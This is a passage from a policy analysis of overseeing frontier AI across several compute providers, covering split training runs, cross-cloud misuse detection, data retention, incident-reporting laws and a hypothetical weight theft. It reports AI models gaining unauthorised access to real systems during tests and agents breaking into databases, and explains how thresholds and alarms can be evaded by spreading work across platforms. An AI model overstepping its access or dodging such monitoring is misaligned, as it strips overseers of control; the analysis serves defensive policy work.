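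The checks would also flag large inference customers. At the same utilisation, a company that used 3,000 chips to answer questions would exceed the rate limit, and that alone would lead the job check to label its work "potentially training". The customer check would then mark the company for inspection, even if it had never trained a model. OpenAI was using roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of them were serving users, its inference alone would have been more than 300 times the limit.

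The job check's limit on total operations is even stricter. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days. A customer running inference on that many chips would therefore have a suspect job after about a month, though it wouldn't reach the customer check's rate limit.

Seferis and Fist think false alarms are tolerable because so few companies can pay for a leading training run. But many more companies can afford 2,640 chips. Their number is hard to estimate because providers don't usually publish how many chips each inference customer uses. Inspectors could handle a few dozen, most of which they would already know, but if there were several hundred, they would need a quick way to set aside the ordinary inference services.

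They could raise the limit. A limit of about 5,300 chips would flag fewer customers, but a developer could complete a 10^26 run in 18 months without reaching it, and Seferis and Fist think a developer would accept a run that long. A limit of about 32,000 chips would flag only the very largest customers, but a developer could complete the same run in as little as 90 days without reaching it.

Rahman and Tajdari say that detecting split runs depends on each provider being able to classify the jobs on its own machines, and they present their classifier as a way to supply that missing ability. A classifier is the obvious way to sort the customers flagged by the rate limit, but using the two together brings back the problem of rollouts. The rate limit would flag Provider B's 35,000 chips whether they were updating weights or generating rollouts. The classifier might then clear the rollouts as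 inference, which would leave 4 × 10^25 FLOP out of the total in the earlier example. To catch this, an inspector would have to ask every large inference customer that also develops models what it does with the outputs.

### When jobs barely communicate

Seferis and Fist admit that their method would fail if a developer could train parts of a model almost independently, with hardly any exchange of data, because nothing would connect the simultaneous jobs. The problem would be worse if each part could also be small. They mention research on training sections of a model separately and combining them later, but note that nobody had shown this working at the scale of leading models.

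They don't think ordinary low-communication training has reached that point, and Larch's figures support this view. In a conventional 90-day run, each site would send 1.6 million terabytes. Cutting that by a factor of 1,000 would still leave 1,600 terabytes, equal to 1,600 copies of the finished model. A provider could easily notice this much traffic if it knew that the other site was also Larch's.

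Their limit for data exchange is the model's size multiplied by the number of weight updates, reduced "by few orders of magnitude". Larch's model is one terabyte, and 90 days of ten-second steps makes about 780,000 updates. Reducing the product by a factor of 1,000 gives a limit of about 780 terabytes. The low-communication run would exceed that, so the customer check would count both sites together.

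The limit works less well for reinforcement learning. If Provider B generates rollouts and receives a few gigabytes at each of 1,000 steps, the total is only a few terabytes, so the customer check wouldn't connect its work with Provider A's, even though Larch was using both to train the same model and wasn't trying to hide it. Cursor's training run used a similar setup. Remote rollouts also now give honest developers a good reason to exchange data with the outside world during training, which Seferis and Fist considered suspicious in itself because training runs normally had no reason to do it.

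More dispersed hardware could make the problem larger. Modelling that Rahman published in May 2026 suggests that such hardware could support training runs above existing thresholds.

Better algorithms will also make the thresholds outdated. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that developers need about a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same capability. If that continued, a model that needed 10^26 operations one year would need only about 3.3 × 10^25 the next, roughly what Provider C alone supplied in the worked example. The detection method would still work, but its thresholds would have to keep falling.

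If no traffic connects two jobs, the official has to rely on the developer's records of which jobs contributed to which model. The Commission already expects Larch to document how it estimated its total, but Ansari found that none of the EU, the UK and the US had set up an independent technical way to check such figures. California may reconsider what it asks developers to count. Its law lists "external verifiability" among the factors for reviewing which developers and models it covers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

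## Detecting misuse and failures when one model runs on several clouds

Once Larch's model is in service, the official also worries that people may use it for fraud or hacking, or that it may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Larch offers the model through its own app and through managed services run by Providers A, B and C, so the operator of each of these four platforms sees only part of the traffic.

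### Screening and pattern detection

A platform can screen each exchange (one prompt and the model's answer), usually with a classifier that scores text for signs of harm. If someone asks Larch's model for working ransomware, the classifier can block the answer at once. The platform doesn't have to keep the text afterwards, so screening works even under zero data retention, where nobody stores prompts and outputs after the model has answered.

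Pattern detection compares many exchanges across sessions, accounts or platforms, and some attacks are visible only this way. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A skilled attacker can also divide a break-in into requests that resemble ordinary IT work, such as listing the machines on a network or writing a script to copy files. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

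Some checks fall between these two levels. On November 29, Amazon began previewing checks that cover a conversation's earlier turns as well as the latest message, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). The customer's application has to supply those turns, so the checks won't normally connect an attacker's steps if the attacker uses a new account or a different platform for each one.

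### Four platforms and 32 requests

Suppose each platform issues an alert when one user sends 20 related suspicious requests within 30 days. If an attacker sent 32 in that period, eight through each of four platforms, none would issue an alert. Pooling the platforms' records would bring the count to 32, which is enough to trigger one.

Pooling raises honest users' totals too. A security company that tests its clients' defences might trigger five flags a month on each platform, or 20 altogether, which is enough for a pooled alarm. If Larch had 500 customers like that and five attackers, its reviewers would receive 505 alarms, about 1% of them caused by attackers.

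The table applies four possible rules to the attacker, the security company, and a university whose students trigger 12 flags on one platform and none elsewhere.

| Rule | Attacker (8 on each platform) | Security company (5 on each) | University (12 on one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records, alarm at 20 | Missed | No alarm | No alarm |
| Pooled records, alarm at 20 | Caught | False alarm | No alarm |
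| Pooled records, alarm at 30 | Caught | No alarm | No alarm |
| Separate records, alarm at 8 | Caught by all four | No alarm | False alarm |

An attacker could stay below a pooled alarm at 30 by sending seven requests through each platform, for a total of 28, or by spreading the 32 requests over two months. The last rule doesn't require the platforms to share anything, but it would flag many customers who did nothing wrong, and an attacker who learned of it could stop at seven requests on each platform.

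The pooled count also depends on investigators recognising that the four accounts belong to one person. If they link only two, they count 16 requests, which doesn't trigger the alarm. If they link three, they count 24. The company identifiers that could connect Larch's subsidiaries wouldn't help much here, because attackers use false names or stolen accounts, and four stolen accounts would lead to four honest companies. Investigators would have to match network addresses, payment details or the wording of prompts. They could also link unrelated accounts, since two strangers who copied the same trick from a web forum might look like one person.

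Comparing the wording of prompts requires someone to store them, including those from innocent customers. The platforms could share less, such as the number of flags for each hashed IP address. Hashing alone is weak protection, because IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses and a computer can hash them all and look for a match. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggested for comparing customer lists, would protect the addresses better.

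However, a count of flags includes only the requests that a classifier found suspicious, so it misses an attacker whose requests all look harmless. This is the best argument for keeping whole conversations.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic made this argument in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest models. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. From June 9, Anthropic required every platform offering either model to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. It already kept such records for its consumer apps, so the change affected businesses with zero data retention, whether they bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

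Anthropic's stated reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. It later wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that it had to correlate records "across time and accounts". It also said it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

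Anthropic limited its own staff's access as well. Only a few approved reviewers could open a conversation, and only if an automated system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A log the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the records after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them.

Anthropic's examples are good evidence that detecting some attacks requires looking for patterns. They don't show how many attacks that screening would have missed were found through the stored records, which is the most important thing to know when weighing the rule against its downsides.

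The rule ended a practice on Amazon Bedrock that many customers had relied on. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, told customers in a 2024 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it neither stored their prompts and outputs nor shared them with the models' developers. At most, it gave developers anonymised figures from its classifiers. Those figures might show a developer that a type of attack was becoming more common, but not that one person was behind it.

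To use Fable 5, customers had to choose a setting that let AWS keep their data and share it with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes AWS's warning that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic's help page, however, said that retained data stayed in the customer's AWS environment. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever received any conversations from Bedrock, especially since AWS withdrew both models three days later. Anthropic had requested the withdrawal because of a US export-control directive.

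### Why customers objected

Many of the objections were legal. As InfoQ explains, Anthropic would become another company handling the customer's data, so regulated businesses would have to amend contracts, update their lists of data processors and reconsider the legal basis for each use. One Reddit commenter had a health-data agreement with AWS but none with Anthropic, so couldn't legally share patients' records with Anthropic. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

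Chris Farris, a security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value lay in being a neutral intermediary between customers and developers. He also complained that AWS introduced the setting at the same time as the models, which gave security teams no time to block it. He warned European companies that US authorities could demand the retained data from Anthropic. This warning is weaker than his other points because AWS is also a US company, but a second copy would still give the authorities a second company to demand the data from.

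Microsoft, which sells Anthropic's models, limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 over the same concern, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

By September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, AWS was again keeping Bedrock conversations within its own boundary. AWS's *Data retention* describes a new setting, aws_review, under which AWS stores the conversations and its own staff do the human review that Anthropic requires. The old sharing setting still exists, but choosing it no longer sends anything to Anthropic. The change restored much of what Bedrock customers had lost, though AWS still had to keep a copy of their conversations. Anthropic was no longer entitled to see Bedrock traffic directly, so it could not combine that traffic with its own records to look for patterns.

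### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The aim was to keep pattern detection without making customers hand their records to Anthropic. A customer that uses all of its options would go through these steps:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log.
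2. The platform writes the customer's prompts and outputs to that storage and keeps no copy.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of the records. They look for signs of stolen credentials and for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons.
4. If they find a worrying pattern, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or outputs.
5. The customer's security staff collect the alert, look up the conversations in their own storage and decide what to do.

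Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage. The customer also needs staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Large banks already have such teams, and many told Anthropic that only their own cleared staff could lawfully read the material. A smaller company might leave alerts unreviewed.

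Anthropic describes the result as having the privacy of zero data retention. That is fair in that Anthropic keeps no conversations, but a copy still exists. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had made this point in August, after Reuters reported the plan. The new scheme helps a company that doesn't trust an outside supplier with its records a lot, but does very little for one that must not create such records at all. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

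Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal work. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to the 30-day rule, screening still applied to all their traffic. But Anthropic had introduced the rule because it thought screening wasn't enough, so it temporarily accepted that gap for these customers. On Bedrock, this exception ends on December 31, 2026.

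### What was running by December

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in the week of November 23 (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, among others). According to Pogorelec, eligible customers can use it on Anthropic's own Claude Platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, and a version of the Claude Platform sold through AWS. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come.

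Several companies monitor Claude for misuse. Anthropic monitors its own platform and apparently also the version of it sold through AWS, since Anthropic handles the retained data there. Amazon operates the safeguards on Bedrock, Google operates them on its managed service, and all the data stays within their systems. Either Anthropic or Amazon may therefore monitor a bank's use of Claude through AWS, depending on which of the two AWS products the bank bought.

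The customer's own staff review the alerts, and nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. This makes sense if someone has broken into an honest company's account, but much less if the customer is misusing the model, because the alert then goes to the culprit. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting which customers are eligible, and it still screens individual exchanges.

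It is harder to establish whether anyone can see a pattern that spans several customers. Anthropic argued that sophisticated misuse can involve many accounts, but it didn't say in its announcement whether the software would compare records across customers. If one company runs the monitoring for many customers, its software could in principle do so. Neither Anthropic nor Pogorelec describes any link between the monitoring done by Amazon, Google and Anthropic. If there is none, the attacker in the invented example would still escape detection, because each platform would analyse only its own eight requests and nobody would analyse all 32 together.

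### How the clouds' terms differ

Customers outside Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are subject to the terms their platform sets. The table is based on Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring terms from August 2026. It leaves out special exemptions. A dash marks a detail that Anthropic doesn't give for that platform.

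| Platform and models | What it keeps | Who holds it | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform, including through AWS: strongest Claude models | Everything, for 30 days | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic staff |
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Everything, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS staff, if flagged |
| Amazon Bedrock: most OpenAI models | Flagged exchanges only, for up to 30 days | AWS | Automated systems |
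| Google Cloud: Claude Fable and Mythos | Everything, for up to 30 days | Google | Google staff, if flagged |
| Google Cloud: models under the ordinary terms | Flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Google | Google staff |
| Microsoft Foundry: strongest Claude models | Everything, for 30 days | – | – |

The two Bedrock rules would leave an investigator with very different evidence. Suppose an attack takes 200 requests and a classifier flags eight. AWS would keep all 200 if the model were Fable 5, but if it were an OpenAI model, AWS would keep only the eight and not the other 192 that might explain them. If the classifier flagged nothing, AWS would have no stored conversations from the OpenAI model. But OpenAI's rule gives honest customers much more privacy, because AWS never stores most of their conversations.

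Google's terms require customers to let Google share Fable 5 conversations with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Both could be true if customers must grant this permission but nobody uses it, as with the old setting on Bedrock. Whether Google shares the data matters because Anthropic could combine Google's records with its own only if it received them.

Google also exempts some large customers from its ordinary logging by default, and others can apply to opt out. Google warns that opting out may not be possible for Fable and Mythos.

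Microsoft's arrangement is less clear. A customer with zero data retention has to open a separate Azure subscription that keeps records in order to use the covered models. Anthropic says that data retained through Bedrock and Google stays with those companies, but gives no such assurance for Microsoft's Foundry.

These rules leave gaps even within one platform. According to AWS, Bedrock keeps no conversations for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker could therefore use Opus for most of a job and Fable only for the hardest steps, leaving a record of only those steps. Bedrock may also process a customer's requests in several regions and store each record in the region that handled the request, so even AWS may have to collect one customer's history from several places.

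Customers don't necessarily have better records. AWS leaves Bedrock's logging off until a customer turns it on. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers keep at least the last 30 days of logs. A customer that follows this advice can help an investigator even if the platform has deleted its own copy.

### Stolen accounts

Someone who steals a company's cloud credentials can run models in the company's name and at its expense. KodeKloud, a training company, describes a case documented by the security firm Sysdig, in which an intruder gained full control of an AWS account in under ten minutes. The intruder looked through the models available in Bedrock and checked that the owner had left logging off. The intruder then ran Claude, Llama and DeepSeek R1, created hidden programs that could issue new Bedrock credentials, and tried to rent chips to train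 a model.

KodeKloud credits its description of the break-in to Sysdig and mentions no warning from AWS or any of the models' developers, though they may still have noticed it. With logging off, the account's owner would have had no record of the prompts, and under Bedrock's usual terms Anthropic wouldn't have seen them either.

This case is also the reverse of the invented example, because the intruder used several developers' models through one cloud. Anthropic could have seen at most what the intruder did with Claude, while AWS's machines handled the requests to all three models. A central record covering only one developer's model would miss part of such an attack, even if every platform contributed to that record.

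In another case, the platform did notice. Microsoft said it discovered in July 2024 that people were using its Azure OpenAI service to produce forbidden content, and then found that they were using access keys stolen from paying customers. It sued them that December. The forbidden content led Microsoft to the stolen keys, so someone who used a stolen key for ordinary work, or resold access to people who did, might have gone unnoticed until the customer got the bill.

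Pattern detection should catch a stolen account more easily than an attack spread over four platforms, because much of the evidence is in one account. That account may suddenly become busy at night or switch from drafting contracts to scanning networks. Its owner can also quickly judge whether the activity is normal, which is a good reason for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to send alerts to the customer.

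The new system also stores those records in the customer's cloud account. An intruder with full control of that account, like the one in Sysdig's case, might be able to delete the conversations and the alerts. A customer could reduce this risk by keeping the records in a separate account with different administrators. It could also send alerts straight to the software its security team already watches, an option that Pogorelec reports the system supports.

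### When the model itself misbehaves

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also looks for cases where an honest user's AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, does something nobody wanted. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.

Suppose Larch's agent does this once at each of 40 companies, ten on each platform. Each company receives one alert, fixes the damage and treats it as a local fault. Someone who saw all 40 alerts would suspect a problem with the latest version of the model.

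Pooling alerts across clouds is much easier for model failures than for misuse, because measuring how often the model fails doesn't require working out whether two accounts belong to the same person. An alert would need only the model's version, the date, the kind of failure and perhaps the tools involved. It could leave out the customer's name and the conversation, although a reviewer would want some way to ask for more detail and to avoid counting the same event twice.

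The companies still have to pass the alerts on to Larch. If alerts go only to customers, Larch may never learn that its model has a fault, and then it can't report the incident. Some customers will keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. Larch could require customers to send back a short, anonymous summary of confirmed failures as a condition of using its strongest models. Larch would then be able to detect many of the failures it could see with 30-day retention, with much less loss of privacy.

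### Training and internal use

The clouds' abuse-detection systems monitor customers who use a finished model through a managed service. They don't cover tests that Larch's own researchers run on unreleased versions using rented servers, or rollouts that a model generates during training. Larch has to monitor both itself, since its providers normally don't read prompts.

Models can do damage during testing. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Anthropic is trying to be both safer and more usable* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's account, attributes them to badly configured or described test environments. The models had internet access by mistake in one case and by design in another. Anthropic responded with a new classifier to block escape attempts, stricter requirements for its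 testing partners and more internal controls, and planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two fair questions from the commentary are how often the classifier raises false alarms and whether a capable model could get around it.

*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic outlined these changes at the same time as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The two address problems that need different monitoring, because alerts to business customers would not have caught a model that escaped from a test.

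The owner of a system that a model breaks into may still notice the intrusion, and a compute provider may notice a test machine contacting unfamiliar addresses. Provider B could help by restricting internet access on Larch's rollout machines to an agreed list of destinations. Watching for outside traffic would work less well, since generating rollouts already involves a lot of it.

Splitting matters less here than it does for public use, because Larch controls every site and can send all the records to one place. But its engineers may install the monitoring at Provider A and forget it, or configure it differently, on machines they rent from Provider B at short notice. An official could check for this by comparing the sites Larch monitors with those on its providers' bills.

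## Reporting an incident and reconstructing what happened

After someone at Larch or one of its providers notices a problem, the official may not hear about it for weeks. Who has to report it, and how soon, depends on which laws apply, what happened and, often, whether anyone was hurt.

### Who has to report, and how fast

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that most of them require serious harm. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model each count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving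 its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Many serious cases would fall below these limits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million AI-assisted scam, about a fortieth of California's limit for property damage.

A developer has 15 days from discovering the incident. The first report can be short, and the developer can amend it later.

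New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions but sets a much shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's text requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, but legislative leaders negotiated the shorter period, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). Only large developers face penalties for failing to report, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

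The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers. (The Act calls a model's developer its "provider", which is easy to confuse with a compute provider.) The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

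The exact deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers who sign the code two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadlines run from the day a developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. Unauthorised copying of weights must be reported within five days even if nobody gets hurt. The Act's own definition doesn't mention stolen weights, so a developer that hasn't signed could argue that it has nothing to report until the thief causes harm.

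Compute providers have separate duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. The EU's *Article 23 Reporting obligations* (2022) gives them 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident, 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and another month to send a final report. For cloud companies, rules the EU adopted in October 2024 define significant incidents to include a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, a loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover (whichever is lower), and a suspected malicious act that compromises data. The 24 and 72 hours start once the provider has looked into a suspicious event and is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred.

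| Law | Who reports | What counts | To whom | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Catastrophic harm; weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; dangerous deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
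| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from reasonable belief; the same 24-hour rule | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers | Serious incidents; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
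| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that put the system on the market | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days at most | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| NIS2 | Cloud companies, data centres and others | Significant disruption, loss or harm, including malicious data breaches | National cybersecurity team or regulator | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | October 2024, through national laws |

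The dates for general-purpose models come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, but the National Law Review confirms that it did not change the duties for general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will receive the incident reports on a system if the same company built both the system and its underlying model.

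### What the laws ask of compute providers

None of the AI laws in the table requires Provider B to report the theft of Larch's weights. In California and New York, the duty falls on the company that trained the model and covers only "its" models, so even a cloud company that builds its own frontier models wouldn't have to report an incident involving Larch's. Provider B could report it voluntarily, since both states accept reports from the public. The EU code requires developers to tell third parties how to report an incident, but it doesn't require those third parties to report.

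An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers and be able to shut down training, according to a State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

In Europe the gap is narrower, because NIS2 does bind the provider. A break-in at Provider B that exposed a customer's files would probably count as a malicious compromise of data. It's less clear whether a theft would count if the thief logged in with a password stolen from one of Larch's engineers, since Provider B's service would then be working as intended. A separate test covers stolen trade secrets, but only the provider's own, so it wouldn't cover the weights, which belong to Larch.

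Even when Provider B has to report, its notice goes to cybersecurity authorities. Article 23 requires those authorities to inform other affected countries and the EU's cybersecurity agency where appropriate, but doesn't mention the AI Office. Provider B must also tell its customers "where appropriate" about incidents likely to harm the service. Copying a file doesn't slow the service down, so Larch may depend on its contract to learn that a file was copied.

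The European Union's July 2026 amendments contain a possible model for a stronger requirement. The maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and services must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. This rule currently covers only high-risk systems, but if it were extended to frontier developers and their compute providers, Larch could insist on getting logs after an incident.

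### A stolen model and three providers

This hypothetical case is set in spring 2027, when New York's law is in force. Larch is a large American developer that has signed the EU code and sells its model in New York. It trained the model with Provider A and serves it from Provider B. An intruder breaks into Provider B's systems and copies the weights to machines that Bramble, a front company, rents from Provider C. Providers B and C are both in the EU. Provider B keeps network logs for 30 days, and Provider C wipes an account's disks seven days after the account closes. Both retention periods are invented.

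| Day | What happens | Who knows what | Clocks | Records at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The intruder copies one terabyte from B to C in 80 seconds | Nobody knows | None | B's log of the destination address expires on day 30 |
| 3 | Bramble starts running the model | C sees an ordinary customer with 16 chips | None | Prompts and outputs exist only on Bramble's disks |
| 20 | An engineer at B spots the transfer | B suspects a break-in | None while B assesses it | B's log has 10 days left |
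| 22 | B confirms the break-in | B knows that someone took a customer's file, but not what it contained | NIS2: warning due on day 23, notification on day 25 | B's log has 8 days left |
| 26 | B tells Larch, as their contract requires | Larch recognises the file as its weights | EU code: report due on day 31. California and New York: none | B's log has 4 days left |
| 30 | B's system deletes the log automatically | Nobody has looked up the destination | EU code still running | The address is gone |
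| 31 | Larch reports to the AI Office | The AI Office knows of the theft, but not where the copy went | EU code: update due by day 59 | – |
| 40 | Someone uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers an injury | The hospital knows of the attack, but not of the model | The hospital's own duties | Bramble's disks hold the evidence |
| 41 | Bramble closes its account | C sees a routine cancellation | None for C | C will wipe the disks on day 48 |
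| 44 | Investigators trace the attack to C, find signs of Larch's model and tell Larch | Larch reasonably believes that the theft led to an injury | New York: day 47. EU code: day 49. California: day 59 | The disks have 4 days left |
| 48 | C wipes the disks | New York and Larch know that the evidence was at C | California still running | The prompts and the stolen copy are gone |

Provider B could have found Provider C by looking up one address on day 22, which was 18 days before the attack. A careful provider might have put that address in its day-25 notification, which should include signs of the intrusion "where available". But the cybersecurity team would still have read the notification as a report about an unidentified file, and might not have hurried.

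New York's deadline falls on day 44, which leaves an official one day to save the disks. Larch could comply with California's law and still report 11 days after Provider C had wiped them. If the patient had not been injured and the case had not met any of the other definitions, Larch would not have had to report to either state.

Provider C hasn't broken any reporting rule, because nobody attacked its own service. A rule like Anthropic's 30-day retention wouldn't have helped either, because Bramble ran the copy on rented servers rather than through a platform that stores conversations. Provider A doesn't appear in the timeline, but it may still hold a copy of the weights, so investigators would also want its access logs to rule out a second leak.

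One of the EU code's opening principles covers part of this problem. It states that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer hears of it, so developers should start documenting before an incident occurs. Larch can do that for its own systems, but the code can't require Provider B to keep a log.

### What to require in advance

By day 44 it's too late to negotiate any of this, so the official would have to impose five requirements beforehand.

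Aligning the companies' reporting deadlines would have helped earliest. If Provider B had been required to tell affected customers when it sent its 24-hour warning, Larch would have known on day 23 and its EU report would have been due on day 28, two days before the log expired. Providers can object that early reports are often wrong and that writing them takes staff away from stopping the intruder, a danger the recitals of NIS2 acknowledge. They also face many deadlines already. Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* describes another EU regime for manufacturers with its own 24-hour and 72-hour steps, and ICO's *Report a NIS incident* lists a 72-hour deadline for digital services in the UK. Adding a two-line customer notice to an existing step would be better than creating a new one. The deadlines would never match perfectly,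 since each company's clock starts when that company learns of the incident.

A common incident number would let officials see that a cybersecurity team's unidentified file, the AI Office's stolen weights and the hospital's attack belong to one case. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission's form follows the code's list of required information. That list doesn't include the number of a related report. NIS2 encourages single reporting portals and common templates, which would be a natural place to issue a common number. But nobody knows at first which events are connected. The hospital would have received its own number on day 40, so the system would need a way to merge cases, and to separate them if investigators had linked them by mistake. A shared number would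 also make it easier for one agency to find another's confidential file, so each agency would still need to control who could open its reports.

The official should also set a minimum period for keeping logs, because thefts can go unnoticed for weeks. Some existing rules cover record-keeping, but they don't set this minimum. California and New York require developers to keep the text they redact from published documents, and the EU code requires them to keep what they have gathered about an incident, in each case for five years. The NIS2 rules require providers to list how long they keep documentation, but let them choose the length.

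The objections to longer retention are cost, privacy and the risk that thieves will steal the logs. A narrow rule that had Provider B keep a year of records showing who sent large amounts of data, where, when and how much, but not the data itself, would answer most of them. A thief could split the weights into small files, so the rule should apply to the running total sent to each destination rather than to single transfers. It would still miss thieves who used many destinations.

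Named contacts are the cheapest of the five. New York will require large developers to give the state a first, second and third contact, but it has no such rule for compute providers. On day 44, Larch needs someone at Provider C who can stop a deletion that night. Lists of names go out of date, and an impostor could use one to trick Provider B into sending them its logs. Each company could instead name a role that someone always covers, agree on a way to verify callers, and test the arrangement twice a year.

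The last requirement, a duty to preserve evidence, would have saved Bramble's disks. Provider C would stop deleting data as soon as it received a credible request, but wouldn't let Larch or anyone else read it until an official obtained legal authority for access. US law already works roughly this way for electronic communications and remote computing services, which must preserve existing records for 90 days if a government body asks. The US rule depends on an official knowing which provider to ask, so Larch should be able to trigger a much shorter hold, perhaps of a week, while the official decides whether to confirm it.

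Provider C could reasonably object that a rival might make false claims to force it to preserve an innocent customer's data, including data that privacy law might require it to delete. A short time limit on preservation and a penalty for false requests would reduce that risk. The preserved disks would also contain a working copy of the stolen model, so Provider C would have to disconnect them from its network and restrict who could access them.

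## Cutting off a developer or a model

After a serious incident, an official may want to save the evidence and also shut down a training run, a model in public use, or all of a company's computing. Heim and colleagues thought providers could easily close a customer's account, but the effect depends on what the customer was running there and what it has elsewhere.

### What each provider can stop

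Provider A can stop a training run on its own machines. If Larch has spread one synchronised run over Providers A and B, either company can halt the whole run. Under Google's newer method, training would continue at the remaining sites. If Larch kept a copy of its last checkpoint somewhere else, it would lose only the work done since then. To resume, it would need tens of thousands of available chips, which would have been much harder to find in May 2026 than in November 2026, when there was a surplus.

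How precisely a provider can cut off a model depends on the contract. A managed model service can remove one model and leave the rest running. A company that rents out servers usually can't tell which model a customer is using, so it has to suspend machines or the whole account. The landlord of a leased site may only be able to cut the power.

| Aim | Who could do it | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
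| Stop a training run | The developer, or the provider hosting the run | Finished models; the same run, if the developer has a checkpoint and finds other chips |
| Stop a model's service | The developer, wherever it controls the service; each provider, on its own machines | Copies on other providers' machines; the developer's other models |
| Stop a company | All its providers together, or a government that can compel them | Any copies of its models that other people hold |

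### Why the training provider loses its hold

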